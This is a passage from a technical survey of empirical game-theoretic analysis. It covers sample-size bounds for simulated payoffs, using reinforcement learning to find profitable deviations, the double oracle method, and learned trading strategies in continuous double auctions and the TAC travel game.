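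The same arithmetic suggests a way to search for equilibria without completing the table. The analyst chooses a few strategies, simulates every profile among them and solves that small game to get a candidate equilibrium. The analyst then simulates deviations from the candidate to strategies outside the small game. One profitable deviation *refutes* the candidate, which is *confirmed* only if no strategy in the full set offers one. After a refutation, the analyst adds the best deviation to the small game and solves it again. This search can still require simulating every profile, because the strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

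Wellman, Reeves and colleagues used this kind of reasoning on the travel game. After more than 37,000 simulated games over ten months, they had evaluated 467 of the 630 profiles in the two-player reduction. They confirmed five as pure equilibria and refuted the other 462. In the four-player reduction, they had evaluated only 1,775 profiles, or 2.4 per cent of the total, and refuted 1,620 of them. When they redrew the payoffs to reflect sampling error, the confirmed equilibria often failed, and the most stable mixture they found had an average regret of 64 points, in a game where scores run to a few thousand.

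### How many runs each payoff needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a safe number of runs. Suppose a payoff always lies within a range of width $c$. The probability that its average over $m$ independent runs is wrong by more than $e$ is at most $2\exp(-2me^2/c^2)$. If the analyst estimates $K$ payoffs and wants all of them to be within $e$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, adding up the $K$ chances of failure gives

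$$m \ge \frac{c^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

runs per profile. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) applied the inequality to empirical games in a similar way.

The three-bidder auction table contains 18 payoffs. Assume for illustration that individual payoffs span a range of 100, and that we want every average to be within 1 point with 95 per cent confidence. Then

$$m \ge \frac{100^2 \times \ln(36/0.05)}{2 \times 1^2} \approx 32{,}900.$$

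The 10,000 runs behind the table would guarantee each payoff only to within 1.8 points, so the difference between two payoffs could be off by up to 3.6. The equilibrium at 0.3 would hold despite an error that large, but the advantage of 0.1 that ruled out bidding 0.5 might not.

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs needed per profile. The number of payoffs matters less, since it appears inside a logarithm. Going from 18 payoffs to the 524 million in the 16-trader game would multiply the runs per profile by 3.6, but the analyst would have to do them for 68 million profiles.

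Hoeffding's formula depends only on the range of the payoffs, not on how much they usually vary. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, replaced it with a bound based on the variance, which they estimate from the same runs. If the standard deviation in the example were known to be 10, a bound of this type would need about 1,750 runs instead of 32,900. They also tried to save samples by no longer sampling strategies once the data had ruled them out. In two-player zero-sum games with 30 strategies, this cut the total number of samples by about 40 per cent at the strictest accuracy they tested. With five strategies there was little to rule out, and because it sampled in repeated rounds, the method needed more samples than a single round.

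Another way to save runs is to adjust payoffs for chance variation. In the supply-chain game, a manufacturer earns more when the simulated customers happen to buy more. The researchers knew the simulator's average demand, so they estimated how strongly payoffs depended on demand and adjusted each average payoff to what it would have been at average demand. This use of demand as a *control variate* reduced the simulation needed by up to half.

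### From accurate payoffs to accurate equilibria

The earlier guarantee for estimated payoffs works in both directions: if every estimate is within $e$ of the true value, a profile's regret in the empirical game differs from its regret in the restricted game by at most $2e$. Write $E_r$ for the set of profiles with regret of at most $r$, $G_X$ for the restricted game and $\hat G_X$ for the empirical game. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues state the result as

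$$E_0(G_X) \subseteq E_{2e}(\hat G_X) \subseteq E_{4e}(G_X).$$

An analyst who keeps every profile with estimated regret up to $2e$ will therefore miss no equilibrium of the restricted game and keep no profile with true regret above $4e$. The list of kept profiles can be long. With $e = 1.8$, the list for the auction includes everyone bidding 0.3, everyone bidding 0.5, and everyone tossing a coin between those two bids, which has an estimated regret of 1.9.

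The survey's experiment with 100 random auctions found spurious equilibria partly because Wellman and colleagues used a wide tolerance for approximate equilibria when they had few runs. In each auction, three bidders competed for four goods, bidding nothing, half or all of each good's marginal value. The tolerance came from a statistical bound that narrowed with more runs, which excluded profiles that 10,000 runs showed not to be equilibria.

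Lanier and colleagues obtain a tighter guarantee for a single two-player equilibrium by weighting each payoff error by the probability that the opponent plays the corresponding strategy in equilibrium. Errors against strategies the opponent never plays therefore don't affect the bound. In three synthetic games, their bounds were four to six times tighter than the standard $2e$ bound. The improvement applies only to the equilibrium returned, so it can't be used to determine whether there are others.

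### Bootstrapped regret

Even a good advance bound can be too cautious to be useful. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a game small enough to solve exactly, which has two bidders, two goods and the fractions 0.3 and 0.7. They ran each profile only 20 times and found an equilibrium in which each bidder uses 0.3 with probability 0.35. The variance-based bound guaranteed payoffs only to within 5.63, which would allow a regret of more than 11.

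The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty from the runs themselves. For each profile, the analyst draws 20 results at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and averages them to make a new payoff table. The analyst then calculates the regret of the same candidate equilibrium in the new table. Repeating this many times shows how much the regret could vary through random sampling. Over 50 repetitions, the average regret was 0.24 and the 95 per cent level was 0.72, while the true regret was 0.01.

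Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, tested whether such levels can be trusted. They generated 1,000 random games for each setting, added noise to the payoffs and solved the resulting empirical games. In the settings they report in detail, the true regret fell below the 95 per cent level between 92 and 97 per cent of the time. This is a good record, although there is no general proof that the bootstrap works for this purpose. The bootstrap also identified some very poor equilibria, with levels that could exceed 70 on payoffs scaled from 0 to 100 when each profile had ten noisy runs.

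They then used the bootstrap to decide when to stop simulating. A popular rule of thumb is to stop when the equilibria no longer change. In their noisiest random games, this rule used 79 runs per profile and left an average regret of 2.6. Stopping when the bootstrapped level fell to 0.5 used 94 runs and left an average regret of 0.9, still above the 0.5 target. The bootstrapped level was at least as high as the true regret in only 90 per cent of cases. For very noisy games, they advise collecting more runs than the stopping rule requires.

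All these guarantees apply only to the restricted game. The payoffs in the earlier four-strategy example have no noise. With strategy 4 left out, every bootstrap table would therefore show zero regret for the equilibrium, even though a player could gain 5 by switching to strategy 4.

If 16 traders mix two strategies in a candidate equilibrium, testing one outside strategy against it takes 16 new profiles, compared with 77.6 million to add that strategy to the full symmetric table. But the analyst needs a strategy to test, and more simulations of the existing strategies will not produce one.

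## Training a best response by reinforcement learning

Training a reinforcement learner against the other players' equilibrium strategies can produce a strategy to test. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that fixing the other players gives the learner a stationary environment. If all the players learned at once, an action that earned a high reward early in training might earn a low one later because the opponents had changed.

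In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman (2018) trained learners this way against equilibria of Zero Intelligence traders. Their market has 16 traders and a market maker, which always offers both to buy and to sell. During a game of 2,000 time steps, each trader arrives about 24 times and is randomly assigned to buy or sell each time.

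### Setting up the learner's problem

At the start of each training game, or *episode*, the simulator draws a strategy from the equilibrium mixture for each of the other 15 traders, who keep their strategies until the game ends. If the mixture gives probability 0.3 to an impatient setting, 4.5 of the 15 are impatient on average, but the number varies between games and the learner never observes it. Over many episodes, the average payoff of a strategy $d$ approaches $u_i(d, \sigma_{-i})$, its expected payoff against the mixture.

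The analyst then chooses what the learner observes. Wright and Wellman used five features: the profit from accepting the best standing offer, the trader's private value for the next unit, the time since the last trade, whether the trader must buy or sell, and a ratio comparing how far recent prices have been above and below the trader's valuation. The actions were Zero Intelligence settings, so the learner could ask for a large surplus in one situation and a small one in another, while an ordinary Zero Intelligence trader draws its surplus from the same range all game.

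The rewards should add up to the payoff that defines the equilibrium. A bonus for trading often might speed up learning, but the learner would then be solving a different game. Wright and Wellman did alter the rewards slightly during training, by limiting them to between −3,000 and 3,000.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. After each action it updates the estimate:

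$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, and the maximum is the estimated value of the best action there. The square brackets contain a new estimate of action $a$'s value. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, and the discount $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

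Suppose the old estimate is 50, the reward is 30, the best action in the next situation is worth 40, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The fresh estimate is $30 + 0.9 \times 40 = 66$. Wright and Wellman set $\alpha$ to one divided by the number of times the learner has tried that action in that situation. On the fourth try, $\alpha = 0.25$, so the new estimate is $0.75 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 66 = 54$. Their game has no discounting, but they found training worked better if $\gamma$ started at 0.9 and rose towards 1.

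During a million training games, Wright and Wellman's learner took a random action one time in ten and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. Without the random actions, it might never have discovered that another action was better. After training, the strategy always takes the highest-valued action. In principle, randomising would not improve it, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture.

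Q-learning provably finds an optimal strategy if there are finitely many situations, rewards are bounded, the learner keeps trying every action, the learning rate falls at a suitable rate, and the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The last condition fails in most markets, because the learner cannot see the other traders' valuations.

### From tables to networks

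A table of Q-values is practical only for a manageable number of situations, but prices and times can take thousands of values. *Tile coding* divides their ranges into tiles and treats all values within a tile alike. It can use several overlapping divisions, called tilings, and estimate an action's value by adding one weight from each. Suppose one tiling splits the time since the last trade at 10, 20 and 30 steps, and another splits it at 5, 15 and 25. Times of 8 and 12 fall in different tiles in the first tiling but the same tile in the second, so what the learner discovers at 8 steps partly carries over to 12.

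Wright and Wellman used a single tiling, which amounts to an ordinary table. They divided each of the four numerical features into three ranges, with cut-offs that split the observations in pilot simulations about evenly. Together with the choice between buying and selling, that gives $3^4 \times 2 = 162$ situations.

A deep neural network replaces both the table and the hand-chosen tiles. Wright (2019), in *Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics*, describes the deep Q-network, in which a function $\phi_\theta(s,a)$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ predicts the Q-value. Training looks for new weights $\theta'$ that reduce the average squared error

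$$J(\theta') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi_{\theta'}(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \phi_\theta(s',a')\big]\big)^2\Big].$$

The inner square brackets contain the same fresh estimate as before, now calculated with the old weights. Unlike a table, the network can generalise to situations that did not occur in training. But adjusting the weights for one situation also changes the predictions for others, including those used to calculate later fresh estimates, so the guarantee for tables no longer applies.

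Policy-gradient methods train a network to output action probabilities directly, and raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. One popular version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much the policy can change in each update. The analyst can keep the same opponents, rewards and final evaluation whichever method they use.

### Measuring the gain

After training, the analyst freezes the learned strategy $\hat d$ and plays it in new simulations against opponents drawn from the same mixture. Its measured gain is an estimate of

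$$g = u_i(\hat d, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

Player $i$'s regret is at least $g$, so a positive $g$ refutes the equilibrium, regardless of how the analyst found the strategy $\hat d$ or how well it was trained.

If the analyst used a player reduction to find the equilibrium, part of a learned strategy's gain over it may come from the approximation. Wright and Wellman found their equilibria in a four-player reduction but tested the learned strategies in the full 16-trader market. They therefore also measured the gain from switching to each hand-written setting in the full market.

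A learned strategy can also profit from a quirk of the simulator. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a learner to beat a strong Go program. The learner steered the game to positions where the program passed too early and lost under the simulator's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted a win for the program.

In this invented example, a trader's payoff varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 300. Over 90,000 simulations, the equilibrium earns 400.0 on average, with a standard error of $300/\sqrt{90{,}000} = 1.0$. The analyst trains five strategies from different random starting points and tests each in 2,500 games, so each average has a standard error of 6. Their average payoffs are 397, 409, 402, 413 and 395.

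The best of the five strategies appears to gain 13 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 24.9. But the analyst picked it because it scored highest, so its score was probably raised by luck. Even if all five strategies were worth 400, the highest of their five average scores would exceed 400 by about 7 points on average.

The analyst therefore plays the chosen strategy in 90,000 new games, where it earns 404.1. The estimated gain is now 4.1, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.0^2} = 1.4$ and a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 6.9. This is good evidence that the regret is at least 1.3. The upper end applies only to the gain from this strategy, and another strategy might gain 50.

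The same bias affects published estimates of *exploitability*, which adds or averages the players' regrets and is common in work on two-player zero-sum games. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, trained ten PPO learners for each seat, tested each over 100,000 games, and summed the highest result from each seat. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, choosing the best of ten raises the estimate by at most about 0.005 per seat on average, which is negligible compared with their estimates of 0.17 to 1.44.

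*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) takes the best of three learners and computes each average over 1,000 games. For the same spread of payoffs, the standard errors are ten times as large as with 100,000 games. The paper describes the result as a lower bound on exploitability. But if the same games are used to choose the best learner and to score it, the estimate can exceed the true value.

### When training finds nothing better

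Write $\Pi$ for the strategies that the learner can represent. Player $i$'s regret then has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon_i(\sigma) ={}& \underbrace{u_i(\hat d,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)}_{\text{gain of the learned strategy}} + \underbrace{\max_{d \in \Pi} u_i(d,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\hat d,\sigma_{-i})}_{\text{missed in training}} \\ &+ \underbrace{\max_{d \in S_i} u_i(d,\sigma_{-i}) - \max_{d \in \Pi} u_i(d,\sigma_{-i})}_{\text{beyond what the learner can represent}}.\end{aligned}$$

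Evaluation measures only the first part. If the analyst can show that the other two add up to at most $\eta$, the regret is at most $g + \eta$. Without such a limit, a run with no gain shows only that this learner failed to find a profitable deviation. Bighashdel and colleagues report that Oliehoek and co-authors (2019) call a profile that survives such a search a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, because a search with more computing power might still find a profitable deviation.

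In small enough games, the best response can be calculated exactly, as Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki note in *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026). *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released programs that calculate exploitability exactly for five games with millions of decision situations, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. The programs need the complete rules of the game, which a simulator of a market or a computer network may not provide in usable form.

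When a strategy's exploitability can be computed exactly, researchers can also measure how much of it a learned best response misses. Timbers and colleagues combined a learned value estimate with a search through future moves, and gave the search access to the opponent's exact strategy. They then compared the exploitability this method found with the exact value.

| Game and opponent | Type of learner | Share of exploitability found |
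|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, random play | table | 99.6% |
| Leduc poker, random play | network | 85.9% |
| Leduc poker, learned opponent | network | 93.3% |
| Liar's dice, random play | network | 94.2% |
| Texas hold'em, random play | network | 98.9% |
| Texas hold'em, always calls | network | 69% |

In Leduc poker, which uses only six cards, the network still missed about a seventh of the exploitability of random play. In Texas hold'em, the learner did worst against a very simple opponent that calls every bet, although a search built on hand-written poker knowledge found 99 per cent of that opponent's exploitability. A good result against one opponent is therefore weak evidence of how well a learner will do against another. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides a learner's winnings by the exact maximum available against each opponent, because a learner can win much more from some opponents than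 from others.

Training a best response is also slower than calculating one exactly, where that is possible. Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train a response in Leduc poker, compared with 30 microseconds to calculate one.

Repeating a failed search gives more information than a single run. Wright adapts a standard confidence interval for this purpose. If $N$ independent searches all fail, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed is at most

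$$1 - \delta^{1/N}.$$

If ten searches all fail to find a profitable deviation, the chance that another search would find one is at most 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. It takes 59 failures to bring that limit below 5 per cent. If a search succeeds and the analyst tests a new equilibrium, Wright divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ among the successive tests, because each test could give false reassurance. The bound applies only to the search procedure used, since a learner that cannot represent the profitable strategy will fail every time.

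### Why training misses profitable strategies

Even against fixed opponents, a learner that observes only part of the game's state may need the whole history to choose its best action. A market participant, for example, cannot see which strategies the others drew at the start of the game, but may be able to infer them from earlier orders. Wright notes that a learner limited to a few recent observations can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the full history. In his network-defence games, he gave the learners the three latest observations, which worked well in his tests, though he acknowledges that a neural network with a longer memory might do better.

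Poor features have a similar effect. If a possible profit of 5 and one of 50 fall within the same range in the table, the learner must respond to both the same way. Dividing each of Wright and Wellman's numerical features into four ranges instead of three would allow a better strategy but make it harder to learn, because the number of situations would increase from 162 to 512, leaving about a third as much data for each.

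Training can fail because the learner never wins a game by chance and so has no successes to learn from. Timbers and colleagues think this happened when they tested a chess program at successive stages of its training. Their learner found a way to beat an early version but not the later ones. The chess program was not particularly strong, since even with search it could not beat the higher levels of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. Better play against it almost certainly existed, but the learner's failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence that it did not. A learner can also settle on a *local optimum*, a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different one would earn more.

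Training can also be unstable. In several of Wright and Wellman's runs, a strategy saved partway through earned more than the final one. They kept the best version and played it in a million new games, which avoids the selection bias in the worked example. In a few other cases, the learned strategy earned less than the best of their ten hand-written settings. The learner could have matched that setting by always choosing it, so apart from sampling error, the shortfall came from training. Wright and Wellman suspect that the runs were too short or that partial observation made Q-learning unstable.

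Whether a learning algorithm works at all can depend on its settings. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, had to use an unusually high learning rate of 0.1 to stop training from stalling. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had underrated PPO and similar methods by tuning them badly. In their 7,000 training runs, which covered 350 combinations of settings, the more specialised game-theoretic methods did not outperform the generic ones. These runs trained complete strategies rather than responses to a fixed opponent, but a badly tuned response learner could make an equilibrium look safer than it is.

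A strategy can also fit its training opponents too narrowly. To study this, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki calculated exact best responses to ten strategies drawn at random from the opponent's mixture, instead of to the whole mixture. A strategy with a probability of 5 per cent is missing from about 60 per cent of such samples, and the response may then be weak against it. Drawing new opponents for every episode largely avoids this.

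Even a perfect response to the whole mixture may do badly against other opponents. This does not affect regret, which depends only on the mixture being tested, but it matters when the analyst adds the strategy to the empirical game and the equilibrium moves. This is one reason to choose training opponents carefully. Wright describes earlier research in which learned strategies did worse against opponents trained in the same way from a different random start.

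The network's design limits the strategies a learner can find, much as a hand-written rule does. In *Beyond Reasoning*, the learner trained to exploit the Liar's Poker agent has three hidden layers of 64 units each. It wins about 1.0 per round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent may have become harder to exploit, or its remaining weaknesses may be too complicated for such a small network to find. The paper therefore calls its estimate of the agent's exploitability a lower bound.

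Trying a larger network is a sensible check, but a larger strategy space doesn't guarantee a better result. Timbers and colleagues point out that the hand-written poker search sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also make two sizes of bet, even though folding and calling were still available.

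## Alternating equilibrium analysis and learning in a double auction

Once a learned strategy refutes an equilibrium, the analyst can add it to the strategy set, solve the larger game and train again. Alternating between solving a game and looking for responses comes from work on robot navigation, where the responses were exact and the procedure provably ended at an equilibrium.

### Double oracle

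McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), considered a robot that must cross a building while an adversary's hidden sensors watch for it. There are far too many routes to list in a payoff table. But if the robot knows how likely each sensor position is, an ordinary shortest-path program quickly finds the route with the lowest expected cost. Game theorists call any method that returns a best response an *oracle*, and *double oracle* uses one for each player. It starts with one arbitrary strategy per player and repeats three steps:

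1. Solve the restricted game that contains only the strategies found so far.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, searching the full game.
3. Add the responses to the restricted game, or stop if it already contains both.

In this invented example, the robot has three routes and the adversary has three places to put a sensor. The numbers are the robot's losses, which the adversary wants to maximize.

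| Route | Sensor in position 1 | Sensor in position 2 | Sensor in position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Starting from route A and position 1, double oracle takes three rounds.

| Round | Strategies included | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Robot's best response | Adversary's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A; 1 | A against 1, cost 8 | B, cost 2 | 1, cost 8 |
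| 2 | A, B; 1 | B against 1, cost 2 | B, cost 2 | 2, cost 6 |
| 3 | A, B; 1, 2 | A and 1 with probability 0.4, B and 2 with 0.6, cost 4.4 | nothing below 4.4 | nothing above 4.4 |

The last two columns also bound the cost in the full game's equilibrium. In round 2, the adversary can guarantee a cost of at least 2 by keeping the sensor in position 1, and the robot can keep it to at most 6 by taking route B. The gap of 4 is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping once this gap is small enough.

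The oracles evaluate route C and position 3, but neither ever enters the restricted game. Against the final mixtures, the robot's cost would be 7 with route C and only 2.2 with position 3.

In a finite game, the procedure always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. It must stop because every round except the last adds at least one new strategy. When it stops, both players' best responses are already in the restricted game, so neither response can earn its player more than the restricted equilibrium does. Since they are best responses in the full game, no other strategy can earn more either.

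In the worst case, double oracle adds every strategy and takes longer than solving the whole game directly. On the robot problem, with a map of 135 by 113 cells and 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues used double oracle to find the equilibrium in 18 seconds and 30 rounds. A standard solver took 8,713 seconds on the whole game, partly because it ran short of memory. On a smaller map with 328 placements, double oracle needed 47 rounds, so it added fewer than 50 of the placements. Finding the robot's routes took at least 90 per cent of the running time.

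The same procedure works with more than two players, each adding its own best response. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) proves that it finds an equilibrium of any finite game in finitely many steps, although in some sequential games the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the game. Outside two-player zero-sum games, there is no single equilibrium value to bound, so the analyst has to track regret instead.

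### When the responses are only approximate

Double oracle can use approximate best responses if their error has a known limit. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) shows that if every response in a two-player zero-sum game earns within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, the procedure stops at a profile with regret of at most $\epsilon$. This is because, when the procedure stops, the response it has found earns no more than the equilibrium, and the true best response can earn at most $\epsilon$ more than the response found.

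Reinforcement learning provides no such $\epsilon$. Suppose that in round 2 of the example, the adversary's oracle fails to find position 2 and returns position 1 again. The procedure then stops with the robot always taking route B at an apparent cost of 2, although a sensor in position 2 would raise the cost to 6. If the oracle had returned position 3, which gives a cost of 3, it would also have missed the best response, but the procedure would have continued, found position 2 in the next round and ended at the same equilibrium as before. Missing the best response may therefore only add rounds if the response found is still an improvement, but it can end the search too early if the response gains nothing.

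The stopping rule also needs to change, because a learner almost never produces exactly the same strategy twice. The analyst stops when the new strategy gains nothing, even if it is not already in the set.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) uses one exact oracle and one learned oracle. Attackers on a graph try to reach flags, and defenders try to intercept them. The attackers choose from a short list of hand-written rules, so their oracle can try each one. The defenders all follow a single fixed rule, but a planner decides which part of the map each of them sees. With $n$ defenders and $|V|$ locations, there could be almost $2^{n|V|}$ ways to do this, so Frost and colleagues train a neural network to propose good ones. They call the result an approximate empirical equilibrium because they have no bound on the network's error.

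On a street map with 200 locations, the expected number of captures fell from two to zero. The quality of the learned oracle doesn't matter for this result, because no defence can allow fewer than zero captures. The exact oracle also found no attacking rule in the list that did better. Apart from sampling error, the profile is therefore an equilibrium of the game with that list of attacks. Such a check is rarely possible in markets, because nobody knows in advance the most a trader could earn.

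### Searching for a trading rule with a genetic algorithm

According to Wellman and colleagues, Phelps and colleagues were the first to generate strategies automatically in EGTA, in 2006. Their perturbation test, described earlier, had suggested that a slightly better Roth-Erev rule might take over their market of twelve traders. They then searched for such a rule with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines parts of the successful ones and occasionally makes random changes.

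Each candidate was a string of 50 bits. Two bits encoded which of four ways it used to pick a markup, three of which learn from profits during trading, and the rest encoded numbers such as the size and variety of the markups. The researchers scored a candidate by adding it to the three existing strategies and counting how many random starting mixtures led the population of traders to adopt it. A population of 100 candidates evolved for 32 generations, which took about 1,800 hours of processor time, or roughly half an hour per candidate. Most of that time must have been spent computing payoffs, since each candidate needed a new payoff table.

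The search selected a simple form of Q-learning with only six possible markups, all small. In the final equilibrium analysis, 97 per cent of starting mixtures led to a population in which about two-thirds of traders used the Q-learning rule and one-third bid their true values. The remaining 3 per cent led to a population in which everyone used GD, compared with 94 per cent before the search.

Phelps and colleagues suspect that the new rule exploits the way they generated the traders' valuations. When neighbouring valuations are a predictable distance apart, a trader close to the market price can add a small markup without losing the trade. Early checks suggested that the rule's success depended heavily on the range of valuations, so its gain in their simulator may not carry over to another market.

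Unlike double oracle, this search was for a strategy that spreads from many starting mixtures, which is not necessarily a best response to any particular equilibrium. The researchers stopped after one search but hoped to repeat the process, adding a new strategy each time.

### Fourteen attempts to beat the market

In *Stronger CDA Strategies through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Schvartzman and Wellman (2009) alternated many times between equilibrium analysis and reinforcement learning in a continuous double auction (CDA) with 16 traders. They systematically evaluated 14 strategies, including Zero Intelligence, ZIP, GD and GDX, while most earlier studies had covered two to five. Three years later, Wiedenbeck and Wellman still described this work as by far the most comprehensive simulation study of this kind of auction.

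Schvartzman and Wellman used Q-learning in place of an exact oracle and tested each learned strategy in further games. If deviating to it brought no gain, they could stop or give the learner different features and try again.

| Equilibrium in the training games | Learned strategies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Intelligence | L1 | gained 20.6 |
| Gjerstad-Dickhaut | L2 to L8 | no gain |
| Gjerstad-Dickhaut | L9 | gained, using a new feature |
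| Later equilibria | L10 to L13 | gained, but only 0.1 in the last round |
| 87.2% L12 and 12.8% L13 | L14 | no gain |

L1 displaced Zero Intelligence easily, but GD was much harder to beat. Strict double oracle would have stopped after L2 and reported GD as the equilibrium. Six more attempts would have seemed to support that conclusion. The eighth attempt succeeded because Schvartzman and Wellman changed what the learner could observe. The earlier learners lacked information they needed, so training them longer might never have helped.

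Under Wright's confidence bound, seven failures of the same search procedure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that another try has at most a 35 per cent chance of success. Even that limit would not have applied to L9, because its new feature made it a different kind of search.

The final equilibrium contains only learned strategies. In an average game, about 14 of the 16 traders use L12 and two use L13. This is good evidence that the learned strategies are stronger than the hand-written ones in this market, because the equilibrium would not hold if a trader could gain by switching to a hand-written strategy. The evidence that no strategy outside the set could beat the equilibrium is weaker. L14 was a single failed attempt, and Wright's bound after one failure is 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. The steady progress before L14 is more reassuring, since the last successful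 strategy gained about a two-hundredth as much as the first. But small gains can also mean that the learner has reached the limit of its current features, as happened with L2 to L8.

The researchers had no rule for choosing which features to add and found useful ones by trial and error. The method therefore automated the search within a set of features but left the choice of features to people. An analyst who writes heuristics has a similar problem, although choosing what a trader should observe requires less knowledge than deciding how it should respond.

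### What the learned rules do

A table of Q-values is hard to interpret, so Schvartzman and Wellman fitted *regression trees* to find out what the learned strategies were doing. A regression tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. To build one, a program tries many possible questions and keeps the one that divides the data into the two most uniform groups. It then divides each group in the same way.

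As an invented example, suppose a learned buyer bids 10 and 12 below its value in two situations late in trading, and 40 and 42 below in two early ones. Splitting the situations by time gives groups with averages of 11 and 41, and every bid is within 1 of its group's average. Splitting them by whether the last price was high might instead pair 10 with 40 and 12 with 42, which would leave every bid 15 away from its group's average. The tree therefore splits on time first, and we can read from it that the buyer holds out for a large profit early and accepts a small one late.

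The tree is a simplified copy of the strategy, so it can miss important exceptions. An analyst can check for this by running the tree in the simulator as its own strategy and comparing its payoff with the original's. If the payoffs are close, the analyst has a rule almost as readable as a heuristic. If the tree earns much less, it leaves out something important about the strategy.

### The cost, and four traders who deviated together

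The study took several months on about 200 machines. Each training run used 7,000 games, so fourteen runs of that length would use 98,000. Estimating payoffs probably took more games than training. The four-player version with 14 strategies has 2,380 profiles, which would require 238,000 games even at 100 games per profile.

The hierarchical reduction to four players made the study feasible, but it meant that four traders learned and deviated together while the other twelve kept to the equilibrium. Each learner therefore faced three others whose strategies were also changing, so its environment was not quite stationary.

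The measured gains could therefore be higher or lower than what one trader would gain alone. Four sellers who all hold out for a higher price may raise it, while one seller who tries this may lose the sale. But if the equilibrium strategy misses a few profitable trades, one learner could take them all, while four would have to share them. So L14's failure doesn't show that a single trader could not gain.

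Wiedenbeck and Wellman designed deviation-preserving reduction to deal with this problem, but not until 2012. A check that took less computation would have been to play L12, L13 and the hand-written strategies as single deviators in the full market of 16.

Traders' equilibrium payoffs did not rise as the strategies became stronger. This is not very surprising, because the profit available to a given buyer and seller is fixed. If a buyer values a unit at 110 and a seller can supply it for 90, they have 20 to divide. A better strategy may win its user a larger share, but when both sides use it, they still have only 20 to divide. Total profit can grow only if traders complete more of the worthwhile trades or match with better partners, and a market that already does this well has little room for improvement. Equilibrium payoff is therefore a poor measure of progress in this kind of search. Regret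 is more informative because it compares a strategy with its alternatives against the same opponents.

### A second test in the travel game

In *Learning Improved Entertainment Trading Strategies for the TAC Travel Game*, Schvartzman and Wellman applied the same method to entertainment-ticket trading, which is one part of a much more complicated game. Each of the game's eight agents trades in 28 auctions at once, 12 of which are double auctions for these tickets. A ticket's value to an agent changes during the game because it depends on the trips the agent is putting together for its clients.

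The University of Michigan team had already tried Q-learning on ticket trading for the 2002 tournament. After more than 1,800 training games, the learned strategy earned nearly 400 points more than not trading tickets, but less than a rule that priced every ticket at 80. The team had been rewriting other parts of its agent during training, and had also introduced a bug that kept the part buying flights and hotels from accounting for tickets the agent had traded.

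The new study changed only the learner. Before training, the strategy set held 47 versions of Michigan's agent, with various ticket-trading rules. The best equilibrium found among them mixed two versions, both of which traded tickets with a rule from a rival agent called WhiteBear. Under that rule, an agent offers slightly more than the lowest asking price but, for most of the game, never more than 66. The rule had produced the best entertainment score in the 2002 tournament.

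The learner observed whether it was buying or selling, which days the ticket was for, how much the ticket was worth to it and how much time had passed. With 101 levels for the ticket's value and 18 for time, there were 7,272 possible situations, each with a choice of 40 profit margins. The learner played far too few games to try every combination often, so each update also adjusted the estimates for similar values, times and margins. Six agents played the equilibrium while two learned. At nine minutes a game, 900 training games amount to more than five days of play.

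| Equilibrium | Average score | Gain of the next learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 18.1% and 81.9% of two existing versions | 3,914 | 61.8 |
| Everyone uses the first learned strategy | 3,975 | 20.0 |
| 29.5% first and 70.5% second learned strategy | 3,964 | not tested |

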